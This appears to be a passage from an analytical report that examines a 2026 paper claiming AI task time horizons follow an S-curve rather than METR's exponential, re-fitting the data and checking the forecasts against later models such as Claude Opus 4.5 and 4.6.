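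They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art when released, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the curve's ceiling, rate and midpoint to minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential. The paper gives no unit for these errors, but it must be square minutes, because in square hours the logistic curve's typical miss would be over five hours, longer than any horizon in the data. Taking square roots gives typical misses of about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

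The paper doesn't state the ceiling either, but it can be estimated from the inflection date, when a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. The nearest models on either side of that date are o3, released in April 2025, and Grok 4, released in July. tdko gives their horizons as 92 and 110 minutes. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes for 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

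Ge and colleagues did not present this as a forecast. They wrote that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that data alone could not rule out either view. The abstract makes the bolder claims that the data do not support exponential growth, even over shorter periods, and that the inflection point "has already passed".

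### Base models times reasoning

Their second model is an attempt to explain why growth might have looked exponential until then. It treats a model's horizon as a product:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base model has strength b, and its reasoning has strength r. Both rise from 0 to 1 along S-curves in release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. Without reasoning training, r is 0 and the last factor is 1.

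A series of such S-curves can look like an exponential. Suppose each new method multiplies the horizon by ten over two years and then stops helping. With one method, a horizon of six minutes grows to one hour and stays there. If a second method takes over just as the first runs out, the horizon reaches ten hours by the end of year four, and a third method takes it to 100 hours by the end of year six. On a logarithmic chart these points lie close to a straight line, but they don't show whether a fourth method is coming. Ge and colleagues therefore read METR's exponential as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They thought that base models had improved exponentially until about 2023, when making them larger became too expensive, and that reasoning had kept up the pace since.

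They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Each S-curve contributes about 1 well before its inflection point and almost nothing well after it, so with three curves the total falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Percentage growth can therefore only slow in this version, whereas the growth of METR's horizons sped up in 2024. Growth can speed up in the full model because its reasoning factor starts to grow only when reasoning models appear. The theorem shows that progress stops when the methods run out, which follows almost directly from giving every method a ceiling. It does not give a date for the plateau.

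The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. Results from before an inflection point barely constrain the curve's ceiling, and at most seven of the 15 models used reasoning.

The two models also put the slowdown at different times. In the first, growth peaked in June 2025. The second stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Its mean squared error of 203.69 can't be compared with the single S-curve's, which was much lower, because Ge and colleagues fitted the second model to passes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons. When they replaced its two S-curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,874.67, which they took as support for S-curves within their model.

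### Why the exponential lost

METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for a two-second horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes, a scale METR had not used for its fit. They acknowledge that they scored the curves on the same data they used for fitting, and that their models have more parameters than the exponential.

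Refitting both curves to METR's published horizons gives errors close to those in the paper, and the four latest models account for more than 90% of the exponential's squared error. All refits in this section are this report's own calculations.

| Model | METR's horizon | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 61 minutes | 82 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 110 minutes | 82 minutes | 117 minutes |
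| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 90 minutes | 128 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 129 minutes | 163 minutes |

The exponential is too low for all four. It did worse in the comparison because AI had improved faster than the long-run trend, which is an odd reason to argue that progress is levelling off.

When the exponential is fitted in minutes, as the S-curve was, its mean squared error is about 90, so about four fifths of the gap between the two published figures comes from the choice of scale. The S-curve still fits better. Even with a penalty for its third parameter, its AIC is better by about 15 points, which would normally be decisive. But this form of AIC gives a ten-minute miss the same weight for every AI model, and METR's horizons were uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5 is an hour or more.

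The S-curve fits poorly on a logarithmic scale. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR had measured about five minutes. That is an error of a factor of 15, but it has little effect on a fit done in minutes.

### The model that was missing

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in the data. METR added it to its public chart on 19 December, more than seven weeks before the paper. The figure was no secret. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview published on 3 January, introduces the subject with Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. (METR's original figure was a minute less.)

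Ge and colleagues describe their data as current and don't mention Opus 4.5. They took the results from METR's public code repository, which may not have included that model yet.

Omitting Opus 4.5 made recent progress look much slower. The horizon's doubling time was about nine months from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the 15 models did appear to show a slowdown, but it was a little over four months from o3 to Opus 4.5. For the day Opus 4.5 came out, the fitted S-curve gives a horizon of 2 hours 44 minutes, which is two hours too low.

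With Opus 4.5 as a sixteenth model, the data no longer favour any particular ceiling:

| Curve fitted to 16 models | Inflection point |
|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | About February 2026 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 17 hours | About June 2026 |
| Exponential | None |

The squared errors of these three curves are within about 2% of each other. Adding one more model that was already public would have moved the inflection point from eight months before publication to the month of publication or later, or eliminated it.

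But Opus 4.5's time horizon was very uncertain. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) gives a range of two to 20 hours, and the lower end is compatible with a ceiling of 3.4 hours. A careful analyst could have included the model and still thought a plateau possible, but would have found it much harder to claim that the inflection point had already passed.

### Later models against the ceiling

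METR's March correction lowered its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same page puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

| Model | Horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the 3.4-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | About 2 to 20 hours | 1.4 |
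| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | – | At least 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours | – | About 12 |

The whole interval for Opus 4.6 is above the estimated ceiling, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new set. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives 5.3 hours, which equals the lower end of the interval, so Opus 4.6 alone doesn't quite show that horizons have passed the ceiling, though the later models do. Most of the human times in METR's latest task set are estimates, as Faisal notes, but they would have to be too long by a factor of more than seven to bring GPT-6 Astra below 5.3 hours.

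The second model allowed more growth, but not enough. On 3 July 2026 it was still close to METR's exponential, which was then at about 4.7 hours. Both of the model's S-curves had passed their inflection points by then, so each could at most double, and the forecast could at most quadruple. Its ceiling was therefore below 19 hours, or 29 hours with the same allowance for the change of tasks.

Defenders of the second model could reply that some new method arrived in 2026 and started another S-curve. That may be true, but the model has no rule for recognising a new method except that horizons have risen above the old ceiling. It could therefore be made to fit any result afterwards, much as the Paris group's curves for sports records could fit any series by starting a new period.

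The exponential fitted to the same 15 models did poorly too:

| Forecast from the 15 models | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| S-curve | 3.0 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Exponential fitted to logarithms | 2.8 hours | 6 hours |
| Exponential fitted in minutes | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| *Reported horizon* | *12 hours* | *About 40 hours* |

All of these forecasts were too low. In February the S-curve was slightly closer than METR's kind of exponential, because it followed the latest models better. By September its ceiling had made it almost flat, and it was too low by a factor of 12, compared with factors of about seven and four for the exponentials.

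### METR's case against logistic fits

METR's argument that it had seen no slowdown was open to challenge in late 2025, given the nine-month doubling time between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its warning that fitting only the left side of a logistic curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes" has held up better, and the 2026 paper is a good example of the problem. Ge and colleagues say METR had found an inflection point far in the future, whereas they found one in the past, and there is no clear answer once Opus 4.5 is added.

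But the same problem also limits what METR can conclude from its own chart. If early data fit almost any ceiling, they also fit a fairly low one, so the R² of 0.98 for METR's exponential doesn't rule out a low ceiling. A better reason to forecast with the exponential is that it doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. It will overshoot once progress slows, but until then it avoids an error like the one in September.

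### Alexander's criticism

Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a mock hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids, ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections. On Astral Codex Ten, he reproduces a chart in which the next model after the analysis is far above the fitted curve. He concludes that an exponential need not start to bend just when someone happens to analyse it.

He treats the curve as a prediction of the likely future, which is too harsh given the paper's stated aim. But the disclaimer doesn't cover the claim that the inflection point "has already passed". That claim was wrong, and it was a forecast even though it put the inflection point in the past, because faster growth later would mean that the steepest part was still to come.

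Alexander also asks anyone who expects AI progress to level off to either explain the mechanism or accept his "as long again" rule. Ge and colleagues offered a reasonable mechanism. New techniques often bring their largest gains early, and reasoning training was little more than a year old. But they estimated the limit of reasoning from the same test results that the limit was supposed to explain, and had no separate evidence for it, for example from the cost of training or the supply of suitable tasks.

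### How much of the argument survives

The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, changes the title from a question to an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point has passed and sensibly calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The original paper had already recommended checking later which curves had forecast best. By that test, the assertion is harder to defend than the question was.

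*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, independently supports the more modest argument that the data can't settle the shape of the trend. It fits four shapes to the abilities of the models in METR's data: a straight line, an accelerating curve, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fit almost equally well, but their forecasts differ a lot. The post concludes that forecasters have to choose between them based on their prior beliefs. This comparison is better than the one in minutes because all four curves describe the same quantity.

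Ge and colleagues were also right that continued exponential growth may depend on new methods, and that past horizons can't show whether those methods will arrive. The 2026 results don't refute this, since they would look the same even if progress were to plateau after the next method. Ge and colleagues were also right that METR's exponential was fragile, though it failed by predicting too little progress rather than too much.
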